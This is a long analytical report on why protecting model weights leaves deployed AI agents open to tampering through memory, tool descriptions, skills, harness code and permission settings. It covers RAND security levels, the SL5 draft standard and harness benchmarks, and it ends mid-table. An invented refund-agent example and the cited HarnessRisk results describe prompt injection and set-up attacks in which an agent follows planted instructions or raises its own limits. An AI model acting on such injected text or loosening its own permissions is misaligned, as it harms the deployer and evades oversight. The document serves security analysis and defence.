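# Why securing model weights alone leaves deployed agent behavior unprotected

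## What a deployed agent is made of

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can carry out a task over many steps instead of answering once. Businesses use agents to answer customers' questions, file expenses and repair code. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by this loop, in which an agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating these steps until it has finished or needs a person to decide something.

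Every agent is built around a model's weights, a file of numbers that is set during training and doesn't change in ordinary use. The strictest security for advanced models, which has graded levels of protection, concentrates on protecting that file from theft and tampering. But much of what a deployed agent does depends on text, settings and code outside the file, and people can rewrite all of those without changing the file. Weight security therefore protects an agent's behavior only to the extent that the behavior comes from the weights.

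### The parts and their names

A model alone only takes in text and returns text. Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Phronix*, call it stateless and stochastic because it keeps nothing between calls except what the caller puts back into the prompt, and it samples a new answer on every call. Everything the model receives at one step is its context, which has a maximum length. The harness is the software that fills the context, passes on the model's requests to act, manages the history and applies permissions.

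Three kinds of stored material feed the harness. One is a memory store, which holds information from earlier sessions that the harness can put back into the context later. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, for instance, memories are files. Several agents can share one store, some with read-only access, and a log records which agent and session wrote each entry. Only part of a store reaches the model at any one time, so an entry can have no effect for months until the harness retrieves it.

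A tool is code that the agent can call, for example to query a database or make a payment. The tool registry lists the available tools. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside services, each entry has a name, an input schema and usually a plain-language description. The model reads these entries to choose tools, and the list may change over time.

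A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, for one kind of task. Microsoft's *Agent Skills* gives expense policies and legal workflows as typical contents, and the agent loads a skill only when it needs it. A skill specifies which tools the model should use for a job, in what order, and what to check along the way. Each tool performs the same operation whenever the model calls it.

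Memory stores, tool registries, skill libraries and the harness are mutable layers because people can change any of them without changing the weights. A configuration is one model plus one particular state of these layers.

*Externalization in LLM Agents*, a long review by Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), explains why developers put so much outside the model. It traces a shift in focus from weights to context to harness. At first, developers improved a system mostly by training a better model. But correcting a single fact in the weights takes retraining or delicate editing that may damage other abilities, and it is hard to inspect what the weights contain. So developers moved changeable knowledge into memory, repeatable procedures into skills, and the rules for dealing with tools and other agents into protocols. Each move relieves the model of something it does unreliably. With a memory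 store, for example, the model only has to recognize and use the lines of a customer's history in its context, rather than recall them. The review interprets the field and relies more on theories of how people use lists and maps than on experiments, but its account of the motive is persuasive. That motive is awkward for security, because developers moved these things out of the weights to make them easy to change.

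Terms for the parts of the harness are not yet standard. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) divides it into memory, skills and protocols, but counts callable tools as skills and system prompts (the deployer's standing instructions) as protocols. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report (Liu, 2026), divides it into eight layers, from the choice of model to the interface through which people start or interrupt the agent.

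Two large developers also divide an agent differently, though both put most of it outside the weights. Anthropic's April 2026 page lists four components: the model, a harness, tools and an environment. Its "harness" means the instructions and guardrails the model operates under, which is narrower than this report's usage, and memory is not a separate component. The environment covers the product in which the agent runs and the files and systems it can reach. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of security risks, follows the path of information. Input enters through the application and a perception stage, then passes to a reasoning core of one or more models. The core draws on memory, tools and reference documents, which the map groups under orchestration, and a rendering stage formats the answer. Google's map better shows where hostile material gets in, since it marks stored malicious data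 and deceptive tool descriptions as risks at particular points, while Anthropic's list makes it easier to see who can set each component.

### One step of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before sending a user's first request to the model, the harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, the tool definitions, a message about file and network permissions, any instructions the developer or user has saved, and a note of the agent's working folder. The user's request comes last. The model then returns either a final message or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Hundreds of rounds can happen before the user gets a final message. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute,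 so the harness can also rewrite the agent's record of its own work.

A little notation makes the dependence exact. Let *s* be everything stored at a given moment: instructions, history, memory store, tool registry, skills and permission settings. The harness selects from *s* and builds a context, *c(s)*. The model, with weights θ, assigns a probability to each possible output given that context, and the system samples one:

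a ~ π_θ(· | c(s))

Here *a* is the action and π_θ is the probability distribution that the weights produce. The harness executes *a* and updates *s*, and the next step starts from the new state. Even when the weights θ are fixed, a different *s* can change the context, which can change the action.

Several research groups write nearly the same expression for an agent's action. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, conditions the action on a system instruction, an observation and whatever the agent has retrieved. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds skills to the list, and its system improves later behavior by updating material outside the model, whose parameters stay fixed. *Memento-Skills* (2026) concludes generally that if the model's parameters θ are fixed, "all adaptation must come from the input".

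That conclusion leaves out one route that matters for security. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the harness into two functions. The first builds the context. The second interprets the model's output, and it may parse, alter or block a proposed action, or ask a person to confirm it. The model therefore samples only a proposal, and the stored state affects what the agent does both before and after the model runs. Someone who edits the second function can change the agent's actions without changing the model's input or output.

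### Told, believing, able, authorized

People can set four things about an agent outside its weights: its instructions, beliefs, abilities and permissions. Its instructions come from its system prompt, skills and user. Its beliefs are only the statements in its context that the model will treat as true, which come from memory entries, documents and tool results. Its tools and credentials determine what it is able to do. The deployer, the organization that put the agent to work, decides what it is authorized to do.

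The first two are hard to separate because both reach the model as text. Codex labels each item in its prompt with a role that indicates how much weight the item should carry, but the label is only another input to the model and doesn't enforce that weight. According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones an attacker has embedded in an email or a calendar event. In prompt injection, the agent follows instructions in material that should only have informed it.

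Agents can do things they are not authorized to do more often than deployers may expect. Suppose a system prompt tells an agent never to email customer data without approval, but the agent has an unrestricted email tool. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that the instruction makes a violation less likely but does not prevent it. The instruction leaves the agent's abilities unchanged, whereas removing the email tool would prevent the violation. Limits on ability can also vary within one product. In Codex, the sandbox that restricts which files and network a command can reach covers the shell tool that Codex supplies, but tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits.

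Hard permissions also leave a gap. Kaptein and colleagues note that access control usually doesn't account for earlier actions, so an agent that may read a database and send email can leak the database, even though each step is permitted.

### A refund agent

An invented example shows how the four parts affect what an agent does. A kitchenware shop runs an agent that handles refunds. Every hour, the shop computes the weights file's checksum, a short number that changes if even one bit of the file changes. A customer writes that a $180 coffee grinder arrived broken twelve days ago, attaches a photograph and asks for a refund. The same order included a $60 kettle, which works. Each row below describes one change, which the shop reverses before the next.

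| What changes | Before | After | Most likely result for the same request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | The model calls the card-refund tool for $180; the harness pays |
| One memory entry | "Grinder delivered; no refund so far" | "Grinder delivered; refunded in full" | The model tells the customer that the shop has already paid |
| One tool description | Store credit: "Use only if the customer asks for credit" | Store credit: "Use for all refunds under $500" | The model issues $180 of store credit |
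| One skill | "Refund the damaged item" | "If any item arrives damaged, refund the whole order" | The model calls the card-refund tool for $240; the harness pays |
| One permission | Refunds up to $300 need no approval | Refunds up to $100 need no approval | The model makes the original $180 call; the harness holds it for a supervisor |

The checksum is the same in every row. The first three changes work through *c(s)*. With the false memory, the agent applies the shop's policy correctly to a wrong fact, so a manager who reviewed the policy would find nothing wrong. The new tool description leaves both tools' code and the agent's abilities unchanged, but it changes the model's information about when each tool is appropriate, and that information also works as an instruction. (The Model Context Protocol requires client software to treat a tool's annotations, the properties that describe its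 behavior, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.) The edited skill is the easiest of the three to find, because it is in a file meant to state the policy, and it affects every damaged order from then on.

In the permission row, only the second function has changed. The context and π_θ are the same, assuming the shop keeps its limit in the harness and does not also describe it in the prompt. Suppose somebody raises the limit to $5,000 instead. This customer still gets $180, and a rerun of last month's requests would look normal too, provided none of them had led the model to propose more than $300. The edit has no effect until the model proposes a refund above the old limit. It can also combine with other edits. Under the changed skill, a $2,400 order with one broken cup produces a $2,400 refund call, which the old limit would have stopped but the new one allows. A reviewer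 who approved the two edits separately, each for a plausible reason, could miss this.

The last column assumes a model that follows instructions fairly readily. A real model would produce these results only some of the time, and a well-trained one might flag a tool description that contradicts the shop's policy. The example shows that the route exists, but finding out how often it works requires measurement.

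### The argument in premises

The case for protecting more than the weights can be set out like this:

1. Weight security protects one artifact, the weights file.
2. A deployed agent's actions depend on more than that file.
3. People can change the rest without touching the file.
4. Such changes can do serious harm.
5. Present legal and company duties mostly do not reach such changes.

Therefore, protection should extend to the rest.

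Premises 2 and 3 are hard to deny when stated this simply, because they describe how developers build agents. Liu lists the third as a benefit, since domain experts can review and update an agent's behavior by editing a file. But "depend on" doesn't specify how much. The weights determine how the model responds to every possible context, including a poisoned one. If training could make models ignore bad memories and suspicious tool descriptions, premise 2 would still be true but would matter much less.

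The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4, which needs evidence that altered layers produce harmful actions and that somebody hostile or careless can reach those layers. Reaching them does not require much access. Ruan and colleagues assume an attacker who can modify neither the weights nor the harness, and they still find four entry points: the user's request, outside content that the agent reads, the memory store and installed skills.

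Premise 5 is the most open to dispute. Liu finds that most governance instruments do not name the harness, and warns that approving a model may silently approve whatever harness someone later puts around it. But a rule can cover the harness without naming it. Liu defines an "AI system" as the model, harness and application together, which is roughly how the European Union's AI Act uses the term, so a duty on the system may already cover the refund limit. Determining whether it does requires reading each instrument.

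Even if all five premises are granted, the conclusion does not require protecting every part of the agent in the same way. For weights, confidentiality is a large part of the concern, because a thief who copies the file can run the model anywhere. The shop's refund policy can be public, but it needs integrity, meaning that nobody changes it without authority.

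## What weight security guarantees

Companies guard model weights closely mainly because a thief who copies them gets a trained model without paying for the training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, sets out this case, and its five security levels have become a common scale for judging how well an AI developer protects its models.

### Why the weights

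RAND chose to focus on weights partly because they are valuable. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing a model's weights would take that kind of money, along with the training data and methods, but someone who steals them needs only the model's architecture, which the file's structure may reveal, and computers to run it on. At 2024 prices, running the model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief can also run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

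The choice was also practical, because weights are easier to guard than the other ingredients. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and training data often comes from public sources. But the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and few people need to read the whole file. Most staff who use the model can work through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights.

This reasoning doesn't apply once a developer has published a model's weights, because, as RAND notes, securing particular copies then has no value. A business that runs a published model as an agent has no secret weights to protect, but it still needs to know that nobody has altered its copy.

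### Attackers and levels

To work out how someone might steal weights, RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, and looked for real cases. They identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods of getting closer to the weights. Many are ordinary, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribery, reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions, armed break-ins and military takeover.

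The experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector would be for five grades of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic protection. They judged eight vectors infeasible for anyone up to crime syndicates and insiders but feasible for states. RAND then placed each defense at the lowest level whose matching attacker could plausibly use the vector that the defense blocks. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

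| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources, at most | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat program |
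| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Complete network isolation except for production use; eight independent layers |

RAND's security levels are based on expert opinion, not measured break-in rates, and they don't guarantee protection. A system at one of the first four levels "can likely thwart" the attackers its level covers, and a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach. Its experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels but disagreed widely on the highest. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

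RAND also limited its scope to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It excluded attacks on a model's integrity and availability. It left out training-data poisoning and most prompt injection because they seldom help anyone steal weights, but kept prompts that cause a system to run an attacker's code. Some of its measures protect integrity anyway, such as frequently comparing systems with a known good configuration at SL3. RAND acknowledged that the omitted problems matter. Because they are omitted, a high security level is not an assessment of a whole agent.

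### Where the leading developers stand

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be near the middle of the scale. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* cited security reviews that put both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3. The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not independently verify the story.

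Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable because outsiders can miss controls, though they can also miss weaknesses. Anthropic's own account is not much more reassuring. According to Faisal, the company's August risk report described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using new chains of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker), as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets that standard. RAND's third grade of attacker includes insiders as senior as a member of the research team. If Anthropic's exclusion covers such people, the company is conceding that it falls short of part of SL3 as well as the levels above it. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

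A developer's security level can also fall while its defenses stay the same, because the levels depend on what attackers can do with a given budget. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources, and proposes a national effort to reach the top level.

### The draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to specify that level. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that drew on security staff from AI labs, data centers and government. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is a set of additions to the US government's standard catalog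 of security controls.

Their threat model starts from the billion-dollar attacker in the last row of the table. They mainly have in mind a lab that is close to automating its own AI research, when a model's work inside the company is worth more than what customers pay to use it. They therefore put the whole operation on a network with no outside connections and nothing the public can reach. The kitchenware shop's refund agent could hardly run there, since it has to receive customers' messages. RAND's SL5 had a similar limit, and RAND called for more research on how to serve models to customers at that level.

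Inside the isolated network, the draft sets up smaller sealed areas, called weight enclaves, for the weights and the systems that must touch them, including those that train and run the model. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and nobody may write code interactively there. A program can run only after it has passed testing and received a cryptographic signature, which shows who approved it and stops matching if anyone changes the program. The AI chips check signatures themselves and will not run unsigned code, even if an attacker controls the computer around them.

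Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might still string together approved operations to carry data out. One remedy they suggest is for the chip to also verify the order of operations. Kaptein and colleagues found the same weakness in agents' permissions.

However, the strict rule on code may not cover the harness. A harness exchanges text with the model, so it doesn't need direct access to the weights, and the draft places systems without that need outside the enclave. Rules there are looser, and experiments that models write and launch can run without full human review, in confined environments with limited privileges. This is sensible for research, but the signature requirement therefore protects the software that runs the model more tightly than the software that turns the model into an agent.

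**Limits on outbound bandwidth.** Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave. If the file has size *S* and the cap is *r*, copying the file out takes at least

t = S / r

Suppose the file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the cap is 100,000 bits per second. The theft would take 160 million seconds, about five years. (These figures are invented; the draft leaves the real limits open.) The cap works even if every other defense fails and nobody notices the attempt. But the weights must be much larger than the outputs that legitimately leave, and the draft calls for other controls where they aren't.

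The cap on outbound data slows the theft of weights because they are large, but it does little to prevent tampering with an agent. A false memory entry is inbound, so the cap doesn't apply to it. Even if it did, a fifty-character entry is about 400 bits and would take only four milliseconds to send.

Two-person rules require two authorized people to approve sensitive operations on protected models or on the cryptographic keys that guard them. For operations on weights, at least one must hold the highest of five internal clearances. The system can enforce two-person approval by splitting a secret so that neither person can act alone. No one may be alone in the protected rooms. Each organization decides which commands need two approvals, so a developer could require them for changes to an agent's permissions, but the draft emphasizes models and keys.

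The draft covers more than secrecy, aiming to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a list of critical assets. Besides the models, the list includes research and software that could help an adversary build comparable models, inputs that an adversary could poison, and outputs that an adversary could use to imitate the model.

All outside data must wait in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it. People then review all or a sample of what the screening flags. The requirement covers prompts, code and configuration files as well as training data, so it applies to much of what ends up in an agent's context. But Thiergart and colleagues call robust detection of hostile content an open research problem and consider the best available defenses insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They list the requirement's feasibility among their main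 open questions.

Even reliable screening would examine only what arrives from outside. If an agent misreads a document and saves a false conclusion to its memory store, or an employee sets a permission too high, the error begins inside the network. Later versions of the standard may deal with some of this. The full standard is meant to build on existing government baselines for high-security systems, and future revisions are expected to address more directly AI models that act as insider threats.

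### If every measure worked

Suppose a developer achieved perfect weight security, so that nobody could obtain a copy of the file or change a parameter in it without permission. The table shows what this would and would not prevent, using the shop's refund agent as the example where an agent is involved.

| Event | Prevented? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign intelligence service copies the file | Yes | It cannot obtain the weights |
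| An employee secretly retrains the model to approve certain claims | Yes | Retraining would alter the parameters without permission |
| The developer trains the model on poisoned data and doesn't notice | No | The file is exactly the one that the developer approved |
| A customer's email contains hidden instructions | No | The correct file receives hostile context |
| Someone adds a false refund to the memory store | No | The correct file works from a false record |
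| A manager raises the refund limit to $5,000 | No | The harness allows more, and the file is the same |
| A rival trains its own model on this model's answers | No | The rival needs the answers, not the file |
| A researcher tells a competitor how the training worked | No | The knowledge is in the researcher's head |

In the notation used earlier, weight security ensures that the θ in π_θ(· | c(s)) is the approved one and that no unauthorized party has a copy. It does not constrain *s*, the stored state from which the harness builds the context. The guarantee still matters because every other assurance about an agent depends on the weights being the approved ones. If an attacker could swap or edit them unnoticed, a deployer could not rely on the developer's safety tests to describe the model in use.

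### Losing capability without losing the file

The last two rows of the table concern secrecy, the part of the problem that weight security addresses best. But a competitor can still gain much of what stealing the weights would provide without having access to them.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. This knowledge is valuable because it lets developers achieve more with the same computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterward, provided the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it.

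A bandwidth cap cannot stop someone from leaking an idea in conversation. Participants in the RAND study thought that an insight as important as the attention mechanism, the core of nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. The study lists 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights, such as looking over someone's shoulder or drawing out a talkative researcher. The experts rated several vectors as feasible even for amateurs, mostly because they exploit defenders' mistakes, such as exposed passwords or careless handling of departing staff.

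Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalization, so that as few people as possible know the whole of anything important. The restrictions are very intrusive at the top level: nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and researchers face travel restrictions and might live on site. The experts mostly agreed that strong measures were necessary but burdensome, and disagreed about when the benefit would justify the burden.

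Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. A company sends a stronger model many prompts, often through ordinary paid access, and keeps the answers. Let *x* be a prompt and *y* the answer that the stronger model, with weights θ, returns. The company then adjusts its own model's weights, φ, to make the recorded answers as probable as possible:

maximize over φ: Σ log π_φ(y | x)

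Distillation makes a copier's model resemble a stronger one on the kinds of prompts the copier collected, without anyone reading the stronger model's weights θ. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors, and at SL3 it recommends limiting how many queries one set of credentials can make. That can slow a copier down, but a company that sells access to a model has to return answers, and a copier with many accounts may be hard to distinguish from many customers.

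It is hard to establish how much distillation achieves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite far less reported compute. They attribute this partly to better algorithms, including distillation from reasoning models. But DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million figure covered only the final training run, and analysts estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware.

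Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also class harnesses as insights worth protecting, because a good harness can get more out of a model without retraining. They warn that methods of this kind are cheap enough for a small team to apply to a publicly available model. They worry about theft of the harness and consider integrity only where it affects secrecy. Their access controls would also make unauthorized edits harder. But even if the whole harness stayed confidential, an employee with permission to edit it could change a line for the worse.

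## How much the software around a model changes what it does

Researchers can measure how much of an agent's behavior comes from outside its weights by running one model in several harnesses on the same tasks. The weights are identical each time, so any difference that persists across repeated runs comes from the surrounding software or its settings.

Most of these experiments count how many tasks an agent completes. Fewer record whether it does harm, which matters more for security. The two kinds of result differ, and the dispute over performance has exposed more of the pitfalls in measuring either.

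### Splitting the variation

Comparing one model in two harnesses can't show whether a harness is better in general or just happens to suit that model. To find out, researchers run every model in every harness, preferably several times, and divide the variation in scores among its sources. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write each score as a sum:

y_mhr = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhr

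Here *y* is the average score of model *m* in harness *h* on run *r*, and μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect, α, is a model's average across all harnesses minus μ. The harness effect, β, is a harness's average across all models minus μ. The interaction, γ, is what remains of a model-harness pairing's average after subtracting μ and both effects, and it is large when a harness suits some models much better than others. The run effect, ε, is a run's score minus the average for its pairing.

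Each term's share is the sum of its squares over all runs, divided by the sum of the squared distances between the scores and μ. If every pairing has the same number of runs, the four shares add up to 100%.

An invented example shows why the interaction between model and harness needs its own share of the variation. Model A completes 60% of its tasks in one harness and 70% in another, while model B completes 70% in the first and 60% in the second. Both harnesses average 65%, so the average harness effect is zero, yet each model's score changes by ten points when the harness changes. Because both models also average 65%, all of the variation comes from the interaction.

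The shares also depend on which models and harnesses are tested. Adding a very weak model raises the model share, and adding a broken harness raises the harness share. A statement such as "the harness explains 20% of performance" therefore describes only the set tested.

### The dispute over performance

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, the choice of harness often matters more than the choice among comparably able models. Part of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro, a test in which agents repair real software. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the highest and lowest scores of the six leading models in the standard harness.

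Leaderboard figures like these come from teams with different budgets, so Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment. They put three models in three harnesses and ran each pairing twice on the same 100 repair tasks. The plainest harness did not retry failed tool calls, compress long histories or check the model's work. The fullest did all three and could also return the agent to an earlier state after an error. Switching from the plainest harness to the fullest raised GLM-5.1's score from 52.5% to 65.5% and the other two models' scores by 8.5 points each. Within any one harness, the three models' scores were at most 5 points apart.

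The experiment's design made this result likely, because Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and deliberately built different harnesses. They acknowledge that the ratio they found is not universal. But the experiment does show that removing retries, checks and history management can lower an agent's score by around ten points while its weights stay the same.

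Five months later, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reached a much more skeptical conclusion. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, three coding harnesses that programmers already use. They also ran the same model in the same harness again with nothing changed, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked.

No harness was consistently best. On the 45 hardest repair tasks, each of the three harnesses came first with two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied for first when running the remaining model. Rerunning an unchanged agent changed the outcome of a median 13% of these tasks, as did switching the harness. Switching the model changed 26%. The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

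A larger set of 445 tasks allowed tighter limits, with eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses on a single model falling within 5 points, with 90% confidence. Averaged over four models, the difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was within 2 points, even though Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. The choice of harness had a clearer effect on cost, which differed by a factor of three to four for one model.

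Plain harnesses did well in Liu and Han's study but badly in Zhang and colleagues', and two differences between the experiments may explain why. First, Zhang and colleagues stopped every agent after 50 steps, so each wasted step left fewer for finishing the task. On the hardest tasks in Liu and Han's study, one model typically took 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. Second, mini-SWE-agent is a simple product that its developers have refined, while Zhang and colleagues built their plainest harness to lack feedback. Liu and Han's study is the better guide to choosing between finished products, but Zhang and colleagues' is more relevant to tampering, since a tampered harness is no longer the product its developers tested.

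### How comparisons exaggerate

Many published gaps between harnesses come from a single run of each model and harness pairing, and such gaps are too large on average. The difference between the best and worst scores can't be negative, so random variation creates a gap even when the harnesses are equally good. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the scores from ten runs of an unchanged agent varied by as much as 6 points, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points. If the standard deviation is exactly 1.5 and the scores follow a bell curve, five identical harnesses run once each will differ by about 3.5 points from best to worst on average, which is more than some gains that vendors advertise.

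Their own data show how a single run can suggest a harness effect that a second run doesn't support. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. When the two runs were combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

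Small task sets also make real effects hard to detect. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. That they found no leader on the hardest tasks is therefore weaker evidence than the bounds from the larger set, and even those bounds don't rule out single-model effects of a few points.

Comparisons can also go wrong before any agent runs. An adapter is the code that connects a harness to a benchmark, passing in the tasks and collecting the answers. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. If some harnesses have better adapters than others, a ranking of them partly measures the quality of the adapters.

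That 54-point difference is relevant evidence for security, though a product ranking should treat it as an error and remove it. The model was the same in both cases, and a modest piece of connecting code determined whether most of the work succeeded. Deployers also need code to connect their agents to their own systems, and nobody publishes benchmarks of that code.

### What produces the large gaps

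Three studies ran all their models in all their harnesses, which makes the split possible. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general office and software tasks. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, such as finding a fact in a long patient history, three times each. The table gives Wang and colleagues' own shares, averaged over four kinds of task. The other rows are this report's calculations from published averages. Those averages do not separate out run-to-run variation, so the interaction share includes it.

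| Experiment | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, three models | 3% | 88% | 9% | In the interaction |
| Yao and colleagues, all ten models | 51% | 11% | 38% | In the interaction |
| Yao and colleagues, without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% | In the interaction |
| Wang and colleagues, five models | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

In *Harness-Bench*, leaving out one of the ten models, Qwen3.8-27B, more than halves the interaction between model and harness. For the other nine, the best and worst harness were 5 to 9.5 points apart, which is not far above what single runs might produce by chance. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in the OpenCode harness and 25.9 in the Goose harness. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, but chance can't plausibly explain a 39-point gap over 274 tasks. They attribute the problem partly to tool use. In some runs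 the model chose unsuitable tools, or regained access after an error but didn't finish the work.

Other large gaps also have mundane causes. With Qwen3.8-27B, Liu and Han found that OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below its rivals on the larger task set. When a response reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode runs ended that way, and 33 of them failed. With a different model, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

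An agent that never delivers an answer gets the same score as one that answers wrongly. On two kinds of medical task, Wang and colleagues found that the share of attempts ending with a usable answer varied by up to 54 points between harnesses. On the questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. They also built a small harness in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time. When they switched off summaries of older history, one model's success rate on browser tasks fell from 44% to about 5%, because the history outgrew the space allowed for it.

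The same causes can reverse a ranking of models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, gave 63 hard command-line tasks to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. In the OpenHands harness, Claude solved 36 and GPT solved 31. In PI, a leaner harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could disappear on a rerun, but its nineteen-task deficit in PI probably would not. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so a command that never finishes can block the whole run. GPT set its own time limits on most of its commands, so it needed less help from the harness.

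*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 52,000 runs, found that the same model can finish properly more often with one harness but do the task better with another. Overall, the evidence on performance suggests that competent harnesses have similar average results and that the model usually accounts for more of the variation than the harness does. A specific mismatch or missing part can still ruin a particular agent's performance.

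### Safe conduct under attack

A harness that helps an agent finish more work might also help it carry out an attacker's instructions. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 128 simulated jobs, using fake accounts, payments and passwords. In each job, a user makes a legitimate request over three messages, and something the agent handles along the way, such as a web page, a set-up guide or a record in its memory, contains a prompt injection. The attacker controls only this material, not the weights or the system prompt.

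The study covered 14 configurations, built from six models and three harnesses (OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes). Each configuration attempted every job three times. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the attack had succeeded, and its verdicts matched automatic checks in 89.7% of a sample. Attack success rates ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%.

GLM-5.2's results varied most across harnesses, with attacks succeeding in 54.7% of runs in OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. The model completed the user's own request in at least 92% of runs in every harness, so the lower attack rates weren't due to incompetence. It explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2% of runs in OpenClaw and only 61.9% in Hermes, yet attacks succeeded more than twice as often in OpenClaw. Recognizing a threat evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will act safely, and the harness can affect whether it does.

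Bai and colleagues sorted the jobs by stage: setting up the harness, adding skills or plug-ins, routine work, storing information, taking consequential actions and recovering from an incident. Attacks on set-up had the highest average success rate in all three harnesses. In these jobs the user has authorized the agent to change settings, and the hostile material typically alters one sensitive value within that change, for example to let more people see a file or to turn off an approval step. The altered value looks like part of the assignment because the user did ask for most of the change.

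A set-up attack also edits a mutable layer when the agent writes the unsafe value into its settings, and the change can remain after the job ends. In the shop example, the agent might raise its own refund limit while carrying out a routine request to update its payment settings.

### The split for HarnessRisk

Bai and colleagues tested four of the models in all three harnesses. Their attack success rates, in percent, form a complete grid.

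| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
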